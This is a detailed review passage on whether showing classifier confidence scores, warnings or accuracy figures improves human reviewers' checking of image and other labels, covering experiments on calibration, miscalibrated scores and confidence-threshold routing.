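Software can also express low confidence in words. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers imagined a system that classifies most photographs itself and defers to a person when its score falls within an uncertain range. Each participant judged 20 photographs in each of four conditions: with the notice "AI model deferred", with the model's answer, with both,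 and with neither.

The notice is a very coarse confidence score, since it shows only that the model was unsure. Participants were right 60.4% of the time when they saw it and 57.4% when they didn't. Seeing the model's answer lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. They did best, at 61.9%, when they saw the notice without the answer.

Label checking most resembles the two conditions in which people saw the model's answer. There were only two possible answers, so participants who were right when the model was wrong had in effect rejected a wrong label. With the answer alone, participants were right in 41.9% of these cases, which is worse than guessing. They averaged 50.6% in the other three conditions, one of which combined the answer with the notice. The other figures in this table are estimates based on the published averages.

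| | Model's answer only | Model's answer and notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 41.9% | About 51% |
| Correct labels rejected | About 29% | About 33% |
| Accuracy | About 56% | About 59% |
| d′ | About 0.35 | About 0.46 |

The notice raised error recall by about nine percentage points, the largest benefit in any of these experiments. Some of this gain came from participants being more willing to reject labels in general, because they also rejected more correct ones. Sensitivity seems to have risen slightly, but a difference of 0.1 in a d′ calculated from rounded averages is too small to rely on.

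Bondi and colleagues think the notice led people to expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. They did not measure how long people took, so they could not check this directly. But the notice also raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9% when participants saw no answer from the model. Participants had no label to distrust in that case, so closer attention is a plausible reason for the improvement.

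If so, the result fits the idea that reviewers look harder at images with low scores. The experiment can't show whether they also skim images with high scores, because the model had deferred on every photograph in it.

The experiment may also exaggerate how much people need such a warning, because participants may have begun the main task trusting the model too much. The model was right on nine out of ten practice examples, but for the main task the experimenters chose photographs on which it was right only half the time. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern in every dataset or use. They also gave the test to two experts who worked with the Serengeti photographs. Both did better with the warning, but two people are too few to establish much.

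### When better-placed trust doesn't improve accuracy

The best-known comparison of decisions with and without confidence scores used US census data from 1994 rather than images. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 people predicted whether individuals in the data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts about each individual, such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. For each one, they made their own prediction, saw any information their version of the software gave about the AI, and then chose between their prediction and the AI's. They gained 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

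Half of the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of 10 that the model was right about similar people. The researchers confirmed that the scores matched the model's actual accuracy very closely. They also varied whether participants saw the model's prediction and whether the model knew the marital status of the person it was making a prediction about, which made eight groups of nine participants.

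Participants who saw the scores chose the AI's prediction more often, mainly when its confidence was above 80%. Those who did not see them chose it about equally often regardless of its confidence. Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern better trust calibration, because people relied on the AI more when it was more likely to be right. But the scores did not significantly change the accuracy of the final answers.

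The reason may be that the participants had little to add to the AI's answers. They were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the AI, and they were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. When the score was low, they knew the AI might be wrong, but their own answer was no more likely to be right. When the score was high, they usually agreed with the AI already, so extra trust changed few answers. People and the AI found the same cases hard, as the previous section described for blurred photographs.

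Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores might improve accuracy if the person had information that the AI lacked. Their experiment included a test of this, in which participants were given marital status but the AI was not. The scores worked no better there. However, the test was weak because marital status added very little information, as the AI was 83% accurate without it and 84% accurate with it.

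Scores may help more with image checking. Liu and colleagues found that people were more accurate than classifiers on low-scoring photographs, but the same was not true of census records. In the income experiment, the scores were well calibrated and people responded to them sensibly, so neither poor calibration nor a failure to notice the scores can explain why accuracy did not improve.

*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, describes a similar result in a simpler task. In three experiments, participants decided which of two kinds of signal they were looking at, either alone or with an automated aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid helped them tell the signals apart, but they performed about equally well whether it gave a two-way answer or a more informative graded judgement. In both cases, they performed far worse than they would have if they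 had combined their own judgement with the aid's in the best way.

### Telling reviewers about the classifier's overall accuracy

Instead of a score for each image, software could show reviewers the classifier's overall accuracy. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) tested this in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*. About 600 participants searched 200 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), 12 of which contained a cancer. They didn't need medical training because the experimenters had made the cancers easy to recognise once someone looked at them. A simulated AI drew red boxes around suspicious areas. It correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group, and the experimenters told half of the participants this figure in advance.

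Participants who knew the AI's accuracy raised more false alarms and had a lower d′ than those who did not, but missed about as many cancers. The effects were small, and false alarms rose only with the two less accurate versions of the AI. Kunar and colleagues warn that information about accuracy can encourage people to trust a system too much.

Participants could easily misunderstand the figure they were given, though. In the most accurate version, the AI put a box around 10 of the 12 cancers, so it did highlight the cancer 83% of the time, as they were told. But it also drew boxes on 47 of the 188 healthy mammograms and put one in the wrong place on a mammogram with cancer. Only 10 of its 58 boxes, or 17%, marked a cancer. A participant who took 83% as the chance that a given box was right would have trusted the boxes far too much.

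A calibrated confidence score avoids this confusion because it gives the chance that a particular label is right, so the mammogram experiment doesn't show that scores for individual images are harmful. But designers can't assume that adding true information about an AI's accuracy is safe, because in that experiment it made people's decisions worse.

In a smaller experiment, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), four radiologists classified 200 suspicious breast lesions as benign or malignant. Their average accuracy was 75.0% without AI, 75.3% when they saw a heatmap of the areas that mattered most to the classifier, and 77.8% when they also saw its answer and its certainty. Because they saw the answer and the certainty together, the improvement may not be due to the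 certainty score.

All four radiologists said that the model's certainty affected their trust in its answer, and that they reconsidered their own decision when the certainty reached 70% to 80% and the heatmap looked plausible. But they saw the answer and the certainty together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the certainty contributed to the improvement, and the answer alone might account for all of it.

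### How large an effect could these experiments have missed?

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that the scores had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Researchers often judge an experiment's sensitivity by the smallest true effect it would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. This is about 2.8 times the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimated effect.

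In the experiment by Ingram and colleagues, each participant saw 20 wrong labels with each interface, so chance alone would move one person's rate of accepting wrong labels by about 8 percentage points, and the difference between that person's rates with two interfaces by about 12 points. Averaged over 74 people, the difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect is 2.8 times this, or just under 4 points.

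| Experiment | What it compared | Smallest effect it would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues | Accuracy with and without the notice | About 2 points |
| Ingram and colleagues | Wrong labels accepted with one score display and with none | About 4 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Final accuracy with and without scores | About 5 points |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues | Final accuracy with and without confidence, for one classifier | About 6 points |

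These are rough, optimistic estimates. The first three account for chance in individual answers but not for differences between people in skill or in how they respond to scores. The last assumes a standard deviation of 7 points in accuracy across participants, because the paper doesn't report one.

Bondi and colleagues ran the most sensitive of the four experiments and found an improvement of 3 points in accuracy. The other three could easily have missed an effect of that size. The experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found a gain of about 2 points with the strongest classifier and a loss of about 5 points with the weakest. With groups of 20 and 21 people, the gain is well below the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect, and the loss is close to it.

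Together, the experiments make it unlikely that confidence scores have a large general effect on reviewers' accuracy. If a percentage beside the label had helped reviewers catch ten more errors in every hundred, Ingram and colleagues would very probably have noticed. The scores could still raise or lower the number caught by three in every hundred, which could matter to a hospital that checks many thousands of images.

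There is less evidence on how often reviewers accept wrong labels, because only two of the experiments measured this in a way that applies to label checking. Showing scores made no detectable difference in one, while a plain warning about uncertain cases reduced acceptance by about nine points in the other. The warning may have worked better because it was easier to act on than a number, or because it appeared only where the model was unreliable, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell which explanation is right.

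Only Ingram and colleagues compared review times with and without scores. They found that scores slowed people down, but participants had to set three sliders for every image, which left little room to save time on high-scored labels.

### What the age of the classifiers changes

The image classifiers in these comparisons are all old by current standards. AlexNet dates from 2012 and VGG-19 from 2014, and Bondi and colleagues published their experiment in 2021. Newer classifiers would make fewer mistakes on the same photographs, but the error rates in the experiments might not change, because the Bondi and Ingram teams both chose their images so that half of the labels were wrong.

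A newer classifier would probably mislabel different images. On clear photographs, participants caught 93% of AlexNet's errors without a score, so a score could add less than seven percentage points. A more accurate classifier's errors are likely to be harder to spot, such as mistaking one species for a similar one. Reviewers would then miss more of them, and a score could make a bigger difference. But it might help less with each error if people also struggle to identify the images that the newer classifier gets wrong.

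The relation between scores and accuracy would also change, and the direction would depend on the classifier. If the difference between the weakest and strongest classifiers in the experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues is real, showing confidence should be more useful with an accurate, well-calibrated classifier than with a poor one. That would favour modern systems, but the evidence comes from small groups of people and heavily distorted photographs.

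The findings about people should stay valid for longer. Reading a bar chart with five labels takes time whichever network produced it, and someone who likes seeing a percentage will probably like it just as much beside a newer model's label. Participants in the income experiment responded sensibly to scores from a simple model trained on tabular data, and there is no obvious reason people would respond differently to the same scores from a larger model.

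## What if the confidence scores are misleading?

Showing the weakest classifier's confidence seemed to do harm in the experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, but the cause could have been either poor calibration or low accuracy. Other researchers have separated the two by changing the scores while holding accuracy fixed, and they find that the damage depends on what is wrong with the scores.

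A score can be wrong in level or in order. If every score is ten points too high, the level is wrong, but the lowest scores still mark the riskiest labels. If wrong labels get scores as high as correct ones, the order is wrong and the scores no longer tell a reviewer where to look. The usual measure of order is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

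$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means every correct label scores higher than every wrong one, 0.5 means the scores are useless for finding errors, and anything lower means wrong labels tend to score higher than correct ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking. The classifier in the first section's calibration table has a calibration error of only 0.03, but its AUROC is about 0.72 if we treat labels in the same row as tied.

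### Pictures the classifier never learned

Unfamiliar pictures are a common source of high-confidence errors. Softmax compares the possible labels only with one another, so a classifier trained on cats and dogs has to call a squirrel one or the other. If the squirrel's picture produces raw numbers of 3.0 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", the classifier labels it "cat" with a score of 92%. Temperature scaling would lower that score, but it would equally lower the score of a real cat with the same raw numbers.

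In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, study models designed to avoid this problem. Engineers train these "calibrated classification models" with a modified objective and extra pictures from outside the known categories, so that unfamiliar pictures get low scores. The researchers compare them with ordinary "uncalibrated" models, which tend to give high scores to everything.

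The task is a fast version of bulk label checking. Each page shows 15 labelled pictures of animals, with a green border where the model's confidence is 80% or more and a yellow border where it is lower. Participants have 15 or 18 seconds to find and correct the wrong labels, and they lose 25 cents of their bonus for each label that is wrong at the end.

*Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 130 people worked with either a calibrated or an uncalibrated model. They checked ten pages of cat and dog images, with an average of three errors per page. People with the calibrated model performed better and became more willing to rely on it over time. Harris and colleagues also describe a manuscript by Alarcon, Harris and others, still in preparation in 2025, in which people performed better and decided faster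 with calibrated models.

Meyers and colleagues analysed how the 130 participants described their strategies. Those with the calibrated model mentioned the coloured borders much more often, while those with the uncalibrated model more often described checking every picture by hand. One participant lost money until deciding to "just focus on the images with the yellow border". These are self-reports, but they fit the idea that reviewers use scores to decide where to look, and stop when the scores don't help.

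### Confident models that are often wrong

Another experiment in the series varied accuracy and confidence separately. Twenty-three people each checked five pages of 15 pictures with each of four models.

| Model | Wrong labels per page | Yellow borders per page |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and confident | 1 | 1 |
| Accurate but unconfident | 1 | 5 |
| Inaccurate and unconfident | 5 | 5 |
| Inaccurate but confident | 5 | 1 |

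Participants finished with the fewest correct labels with the inaccurate but confident model. It is most useful to compare the two inaccurate models, because both left five errors to find on each page. One marked about as many pictures as it got wrong, while the confident one put green borders around at least four of its five errors. Participants did significantly worse with the confident one.

Unnecessary warnings did much less harm. People performed about equally well with the two accurate models, even though one put at least four needless yellow borders on every page. A needless warning makes reviewers recheck a correct label, but a green border around a wrong label may keep them from checking it in time.

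A software fault makes the size of the loss uncertain. On one page of the inaccurate but confident model, the program treated two wrong labels as correct, so it penalised participants who fixed them. Unless the researchers corrected for this, it could have lowered the average by up to 0.4 pictures per page in the condition that came out worst. Participants also decided most slowly with this model, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the accurate and confident model, and the researchers acknowledged that they had too few participants to study decision time properly.

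*Are you sure about that?* (Capiola, Harris and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which each participant again worked with models of varying accuracy and confidence. In most comparisons, people trusted the confident but inaccurate models less, performed worse with them and took longer to decide. The lower trust suggests that people noticed something was wrong, but they still performed worse, presumably because they couldn't tell which green borders were wrong.

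### When the borders mark every error

In the 2025 experiment by Harris and colleagues, the borders were as informative as possible. Every page had five wrong labels, and all five had yellow borders. Each of the 130 participants checked five pages, with 18 seconds per page. One group saw only cats and dogs, so the model's errors were on animals it had learned to classify. For the second group, all the errors were on different small mammals, such as squirrels, which participants had to relabel "other".

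| | Errors on cats and dogs | Errors on other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected per page, out of five | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Share of errors corrected | 91% | 85% |
| Average time to correct an error | 9.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| How well people felt they understood the model (1 to 5) | 2.85 | 3.18 |

The researchers had expected people to do better with the unfamiliar animals, because the reason for the low confidence would be obvious. People were faster and felt they understood that model better, but they corrected fewer errors.

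Harris and colleagues suggest complacency as one explanation. The model flagged every unfamiliar animal, so participants may have come to rely on it, scanned less and paid less attention. But scanning less should not have lowered their scores, because every error had a yellow border. Someone who ignored every green picture and corrected every yellow one would have scored five out of five. Complacency could explain the result only if it also made people careless about the pictures the model had flagged.

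The bonuses also suggest that participants did not just follow the borders. Participants earned an average of $3.30 out of a possible $5.00, so about seven labels were still wrong at the end of the five pages. Only about three of these were errors they had missed. If the payments followed the stated rules, participants must also have changed about four of the 50 correct labels, or 8%. Some told the researchers that they had checked every picture anyway.

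The researchers caution that the difference was small and could be spurious. The reported p-value of 0.001 makes chance differences between the two groups of people an unlikely cause, but it doesn't account for the choice of pictures. The gap of 0.32 errors per page adds up to 1.6 errors out of 25 over the whole task. If everyone in a group saw the same pictures, two pictures of small mammals that most people found hard to recognise would be enough to produce that gap.

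The time limit may also have made one group look faster than it was. A correction that would have taken 20 seconds never happened, so it was counted as a missed error and left out of the average time. The group that missed more errors could have had the lower average partly because its slowest corrections were missing. Because there are so many other possible explanations, the experiment is weak evidence that accurate flags make reviewers complacent.

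None of these experiments included a group that saw no borders, so they can't show whether the borders helped or hurt reviewers. The borders in the 2025 experiment were also far more accurate than calibration alone could make them. With the same 80% cut-off, the classifier in the first section's calibration table, despite its small calibration error, would put green borders around 65 of its 100 errors. The 91% and 85% correction rates come from reviewers who had nearly perfect warnings, and they still missed roughly one error in ten.

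### Scores that are ten points too high or too low

The city-photograph experiment from the first section tests scores that are too high or too low on average. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer with its confidence shown as a percentage and a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer. People averaged 65% correct on these photographs without help. The AI's accuracy was 70% throughout, but its average confidence score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

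In the first experiment, 126 people practised on ten photographs without being told the correct answers. Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI then recognised it as underconfident, and only 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident. Most thought the scores were about right. Random guessing among the three possible descriptions would have been right a third of the time.

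Participants had almost no chance of detecting the ten-point gap, though, because they had no correct answers to compare with the scores. A reviewer who gets no feedback would also be unlikely to discover that a classifier is overconfident by ten points. Even with feedback, ten photographs would have been too few, because the standard error of an accuracy rate measured on ten photographs is about 14 points, which is larger than the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, someone would need to see about 165 photographs with their correct answers.

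The second experiment gave another 126 people much more help. Before the practice photographs, a notice told them whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also saw the correct answer after each practice photograph and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. About three quarters of those with miscalibrated scores now described them correctly, but about a quarter still didn't, even though the notice had told them.

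Both experiments then measured how much people improved on their first answers over 30 more photographs, without feedback.

| AI's average score | Gain in accuracy without the extra help | Gain in accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Miscalibrated scores reduced people's accuracy by about five percentage points, roughly 40% of the improvement they would have got from the AI with calibrated scores. A rough 95% interval for the loss due to overconfidence in the first experiment, based on the published standard deviations, is 1 to 8 points. People in every group still improved on their own first answers, but no group saw the AI's answers without scores, so these results don't show whether miscalibrated scores are better or worse than no scores.

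Overconfident and underconfident scores led to different mistakes. With overconfident scores, the paper's measure of switching to the AI's wrong answers rose from 28% to 41%, but people adopted its correct answers no more often than with calibrated scores. With underconfident scores, people adopted fewer of its correct answers. For someone checking labels, these results roughly correspond to missing more errors when scores are overconfident and rejecting more correct labels when they are underconfident. The comparison is approximate because the participants had already given their own answers.

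Telling people about overconfidence lowered the measure of switching to wrong answers from 41% to 32%, but people also took up fewer of the AI's correct answers, and the gain in accuracy hardly changed. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the AI was as accurate as before. Li and colleagues conclude that distrusting the scores led people to distrust the predictions too.

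The wording of the notice may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that reported 90% confidence but was right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, which is twice the real one. A participant who took the example literally would have read an average score of 80% as 60% and rejected too many of the AI's answers. This doesn't explain the results for the underconfident AI, where a similar notice should have led people to accept more answers but made no significant difference. A notice that gave the actual accuracy of labels at each score might work better than a general warning, but these experiments did not test one.

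### Confidence that points the wrong way

Confidence scores seem to do more harm when they rank answers in the wrong order than when they are too high or too low overall. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers (*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at a 2026 conference). Participants answered alone, saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of the puzzles, while the AI was right on half.

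On eight of the 20 puzzles, the AI gave correct advice with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence. On seven, its confidence was misleading, either high for wrong advice or low for correct advice. It had medium confidence on the other five. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the first eight puzzles, but by only 2 points on the seven with misleading confidence.

Some participants solved a puzzle correctly and then saw wrong advice. The researchers' measure of how often they gave up their correct answers, which is over-reliance in the strict sense, was about three times as high when the advice came with high confidence (0.46, compared with 0.14). Low confidence also led people to dismiss good advice. The matching measure of how often they kept a wrong answer despite correct advice was more than ten times as high with low confidence as with high confidence.

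People didn't seem to find the AI's help much less useful when its confidence was misleading. On a four-point scale, they rated it 2.09 on average when the confidence was misleading and 2.21 when it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant but small, given that the help had raised accuracy by 2 points in the first case and 20 in the second.

Fregosi and colleagues use "miscalibrated" and "calibrated" in an unusual sense to describe the two kinds of puzzle. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier gives some wrong labels high scores and some correct labels low ones. The 18-point difference compares the most helpful individual scores with the most harmful ones, so it would overstate the gain from recalibrating a real classifier. It is better read as an estimate of how strongly people respond to confidence. The two sets also contained different puzzles, shown to everyone in the same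 order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

The participants were given puzzles rather than images, and they could not solve most of them alone. Someone checking whether a picture shows a cat has much stronger evidence of their own and should be harder to mislead. Blurred photographs and difficult medical images are probably more like the puzzles.

### Can recalibrating the scores change decisions?

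Developers can correct an overconfident classifier's scores, but this may not change how people use them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this with weather forecasts and loans. In the weather task, 150 people saw a predicted chance of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, 175 people acting as loan officers rated how likely they were to approve each loan, then saw the model's estimate of the chance of repayment and could change their rating.

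The researchers recalibrated a neural network with isotonic regression, which corrects each score but never moves a lower score above a higher one. This reduced the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain predictions and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loan predictions. Yet people's decisions followed the corrected predictions about as closely as the uncorrected ones, and their stated trust in the model did not differ significantly.

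This result is compatible with the one from Li and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Nizri and colleagues calculated the correlation between the model's probabilities and people's ratings. Correlation ignores overall level, so it would stay the same if every probability rose by ten points and people's ratings rose in step, even though people might then cancel more picnics. Li and colleagues measured accuracy, which falls when people accept too many or too few of the AI's answers.

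Nizri and colleagues also tried a further correction based on prospect theory, a theory from behavioural economics according to which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If people react to "90%" as though it meant 80%, the software can display 90% when the true probability is 80%. The standard formula for how people perceive a probability $p$ is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

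and the software displayed an approximate inverse of it, with $\gamma = 0.71$, a value from an international survey. With this correction, people's decisions followed the calibrated model's predictions more closely in both tasks. Whether the decisions were better is a separate matter, since a person can follow a prediction closely and still be wrong.

The corrected numbers are deliberately miscalibrated, and other evidence suggests that this can help. Nizri and colleagues describe experiments that Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou published in 2022, in which presenting an AI as more confident than it was made people's final decisions more accurate. The effect appeared in several tasks, and simulations supported it.

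The estimate by Berger and colleagues suggests that people often ignore good advice, which makes the finding plausible. Inflated scores would lead more people to switch to the AI's answer, which helps if the AI is right in most of the disagreements. In the city experiment, the AI was only five points more accurate than people were, so extra switching could not have helped much. Even so, people did not adopt more of the AI's correct answers when it was overconfident, which suggests that exaggeration can fail for other reasons too.

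Exaggerated confidence scores can make reviewers miss more wrong labels even when final accuracy improves. Suppose a reviewer is inclined to reject 100 labels, of which 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. After seeing inflated scores, the reviewer keeps 10% of each group. This prevents six false rejections but lets through four errors. If the reviewer always replaces a wrong label with the right one, the batch ends up with two more correct labels than it would have without the scores.

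Nizri and colleagues also mention an experiment closer to image review, in which Barbosa and others added class probabilities to a classifier's labels for ambiguous pictures of animals. The probabilities did not significantly improve how well people's trust matched the classifier's reliability, and in some cases made people more sceptical. Even when a classifier is well calibrated, its output may be of little use for pictures that everyone finds ambiguous.

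### How many errors can have high scores?

A classifier's calibration error doesn't reveal what share of its errors have high scores. If $h$ is the share of labels with high scores, $a_h$ is the accuracy of those labels and $a$ is the accuracy of all labels, then

$$\text{share of errors with high scores} = \frac{h\,(1-a_h)}{1-a}$$

Because $1-a_h$ is tiny for a good classifier, a small mistake in the scores can make a large difference. Suppose a classifier with 98% accuracy labels 10,000 pictures. It gives 9,600 of them scores above 0.9, averaging 0.99, and the other 400 scores averaging 0.74. These numbers and the two variations below are invented.

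| | Errors above 0.9 | Errors below 0.9 | Share of errors above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated | 96 | 104 | 48% |
| High scores one point too high | 192 | 104 | 65% |
| The same, plus 100 unfamiliar pictures scored above 0.9 | 292 | 104 | 74% |

In the second row, labels with an average score of 99% are right only 98% of the time. The calibration error is still about 0.01, which most developers would consider excellent, but the number of high-confidence errors has doubled. The third row adds pictures from outside the classifier's categories, and the classifier mislabels all of them. A test on familiar pictures would not include them, so the reported calibration error would stay the same.

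The skimming reviewer in the second section breaks even when 57% of a classifier's errors have low scores. Even the perfectly calibrated classifier reaches only 52%, and the other two are well below the break-even point. An accurate classifier may therefore make fewer errors but have scores that are less useful for finding them.

Vision-language models, which take a picture and answer in text, complicate the measurement. Li and colleagues note that language models can express confidence in words, and that some give highly confident answers that are wrong. A percentage written in a model's answer is different from a softmax score, so good calibration in one doesn't establish good calibration in the other. Anyone who plans to show reviewers the written percentage has to test the calibration of that percentage itself.

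An organisation can measure its own high-confidence errors by drawing a random sample of high-scored labels and having people label the same pictures without seeing the classifier's answers. The sample has to be large because such errors are rare among high-scored labels, even when they make up most of the errors overall. About 1,000 pictures would give an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 2% from one of 1%. The sample should come from the pictures that reviewers check, since the classifier's original test set would leave out unfamiliar subjects such as squirrels.

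## Do reviewers beat a simple confidence cut-off, and should scores select the images instead?

Software can use confidence scores without showing them to anyone. It can accept every label above a certain score and reject the rest without a reviewer, or it can accept the high-scoring labels and send the rest to a reviewer. Reviewers who see the scores don't reliably beat the fully automatic rule. They seem to add more when they check only the low-scoring labels, but then nobody looks at the high-confidence errors.

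### How a cut-off works

A confidence cut-off accepts a label if its score $s$ is at least some threshold $T$, and rejects it otherwise. It makes the right decision when it accepts a correct label or rejects a wrong one, so its accuracy is

$$A(T) = P(\text{right and } s \ge T) + P(\text{wrong and } s < T)$$

If the scores are calibrated and a missed error is as bad as a false rejection, the best threshold is 0.5, because labels that score lower are more likely to be wrong than right. If a missed error is four times as bad, the best threshold is 0.8.

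With an accurate classifier, this rule may find no errors. The classifier in the first section's calibration table gives no label a score below 0.6, so the most accurate cut-off accepts all 1,000 labels, of which 900 are correct. A threshold of 0.9 would catch 65 of the 100 errors but also reject 235 correct labels, lowering the accuracy of its decisions from 90% to 73%. A cut-off also can't replace a wrong label with the right one.

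### People with scores against the cut-off

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared a confidence cut-off with people who judged the same classifier's labels. They recruited 320 members of the public online. About half judged labels for photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories of animals and everyday objects, and the others judged labels for photographs of 120 dog breeds. The labels came from ResNet-34, an image classifier that is right about 73% of the time on ImageNet.

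Participants read a short definition of each label, looked at three example pictures, and then answered yes or no to whether the label was right. The researchers mainly wanted to test visual explanations, so most participants also saw a heatmap or three similar pictures from the classifier's training data. Thirty people for ImageNet and 35 for dogs saw only the photograph, the label and the score. The researchers excluded anyone who failed too many of ten easy attention checks, so these participants were probably more careful than average.

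Half of the ordinary photographs in the test had wrong labels. To estimate how people would do on the full collections, Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results by how common each combination of score and correctness was in those collections. They set the cut-off at the most accurate threshold for each collection (0.55 for ImageNet and 0.50 for dogs).

| | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 80.8% | 81.1% |
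| People who saw only the score | 84.8% | 76.5% |

The four-point lead on ImageNet is doubtful because the two figures cover different photographs. The experiment left out labels with scores from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8, which make up about a fifth of the collection, but the cut-off's figure includes them. Nguyen and colleagues considered these labels too few to matter, but the labels are fairly hard for a cut-off because their scores are close to its threshold.

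Their appendix gives enough detail to recalculate the cut-off's accuracy on the ranges of scores that people judged, which contain 38,523 ImageNet photographs. The cut-off is right on 28,967 of them, where a high score went with a correct label or a low score with a wrong one. It is wrong on 2,908, where the opposite happened. On the remaining 6,648, with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, it is right about 56% of the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore 84.8%, the same as the estimate for people. For dogs, the same calculation gives about 85.0%, so the gap by which people trail the cut-off grows from about five points to almost nine.

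On ImageNet, participants who saw both the score and a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. People can therefore beat the cut-off on everyday objects, but this experiment gives little evidence that they do so with the score alone.

The researchers suggest that people did badly on dogs because most of them knew little about breeds. That is plausible, but whether participants thought they knew the breed made little difference. Participants shown only the score were right 61.9% of the time when they said they knew the breed and 61.6% when they said they didn't. Both figures include some photographs that the researchers had subtly altered to fool the classifier.

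### How people handled high-confidence errors

The appendix sorts the photographs into easy, medium and hard, according to whether the score was a good guide to whether the label was correct. For example, a photograph with a score of 0.8 or more is "easy" if its label is correct and "hard" if it is wrong. Rearranging the results by score shows how the score-only groups treated labels at each level of confidence.

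| Score | ImageNet: correct labels accepted | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: correct labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 92% | 43% | 87% | 26% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 89% | 59% | 74% | 33% |
| Below 0.3 | 76% | 79% | 64% | 67% |

People rejected 79% of the low-scored errors on ImageNet but only 43% of the high-scored ones. For dogs, the figures were 67% and 26%. Each percentage is based on roughly 100 judgements, so it could easily be off by up to ten points, but the differences in rejection rates are much larger.

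People did better than the cut-off on high-confidence errors, all of which it accepts, but worse on confident labels that were correct. In the dog photographs, 71% of the labels were both confident and correct. People rejected 13% of these, which alone lowered their accuracy by more than nine points.

On ImageNet, people's sensitivity (d′) was similar at every level of confidence, at about 1.2 for high scores, 1.4 for medium scores and 1.5 for low ones. Their readiness to reject labels changed much more, with the criterion $c$ falling from 0.80 for high scores to about −0.05 for low ones. A reviewer who combined the score sensibly with the visual evidence would also reject low-scored labels more readily.

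But every group in this experiment had the score, so the experiment can't show how much the scores contributed to this pattern. If the classifier labels a Gordon setter as a Bernese mountain dog with 90% confidence, the two breeds probably look alike to most people too, whether or not they see the score.

A follow-up, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), used a similar yes-or-no task with a deeper network, ResNet-50, and birds instead of dogs. Participants who saw only the label and score correctly judged 81.6% of the ImageNet labels and 65.5% of the bird labels. About half of the labels were wrong, so these figures are not comparable with the weighted 2021 figures.

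The follow-up's appendix shows the same weakness for high-confidence errors.

| | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong labels rejected | 70% | 41% |
| Wrong labels rejected, score below 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| Wrong labels rejected, score of 0.75 or more | 55% | 24% |
| Correct labels accepted | 92% | 90% |

High-confidence errors were also more common among the birds, making up 39% of the wrong labels that these participants judged, compared with 17% on ImageNet. Scores may therefore be least useful when the categories are unfamiliar and reviewers need the most help. This study didn't have a group without scores either.

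### Letting the scores choose what people see

People made many of their mistakes by rejecting correct labels that had high confidence scores, which suggests that it would be better not to ask reviewers about those labels. With routing, the classifier labels every image, the software accepts labels with scores above a threshold, and only the rest go into a queue for a reviewer to keep or correct. An organisation can set the threshold using a sample of images whose correct labels it knows, or choose one that puts as many images in the queue as its reviewers have time to check.

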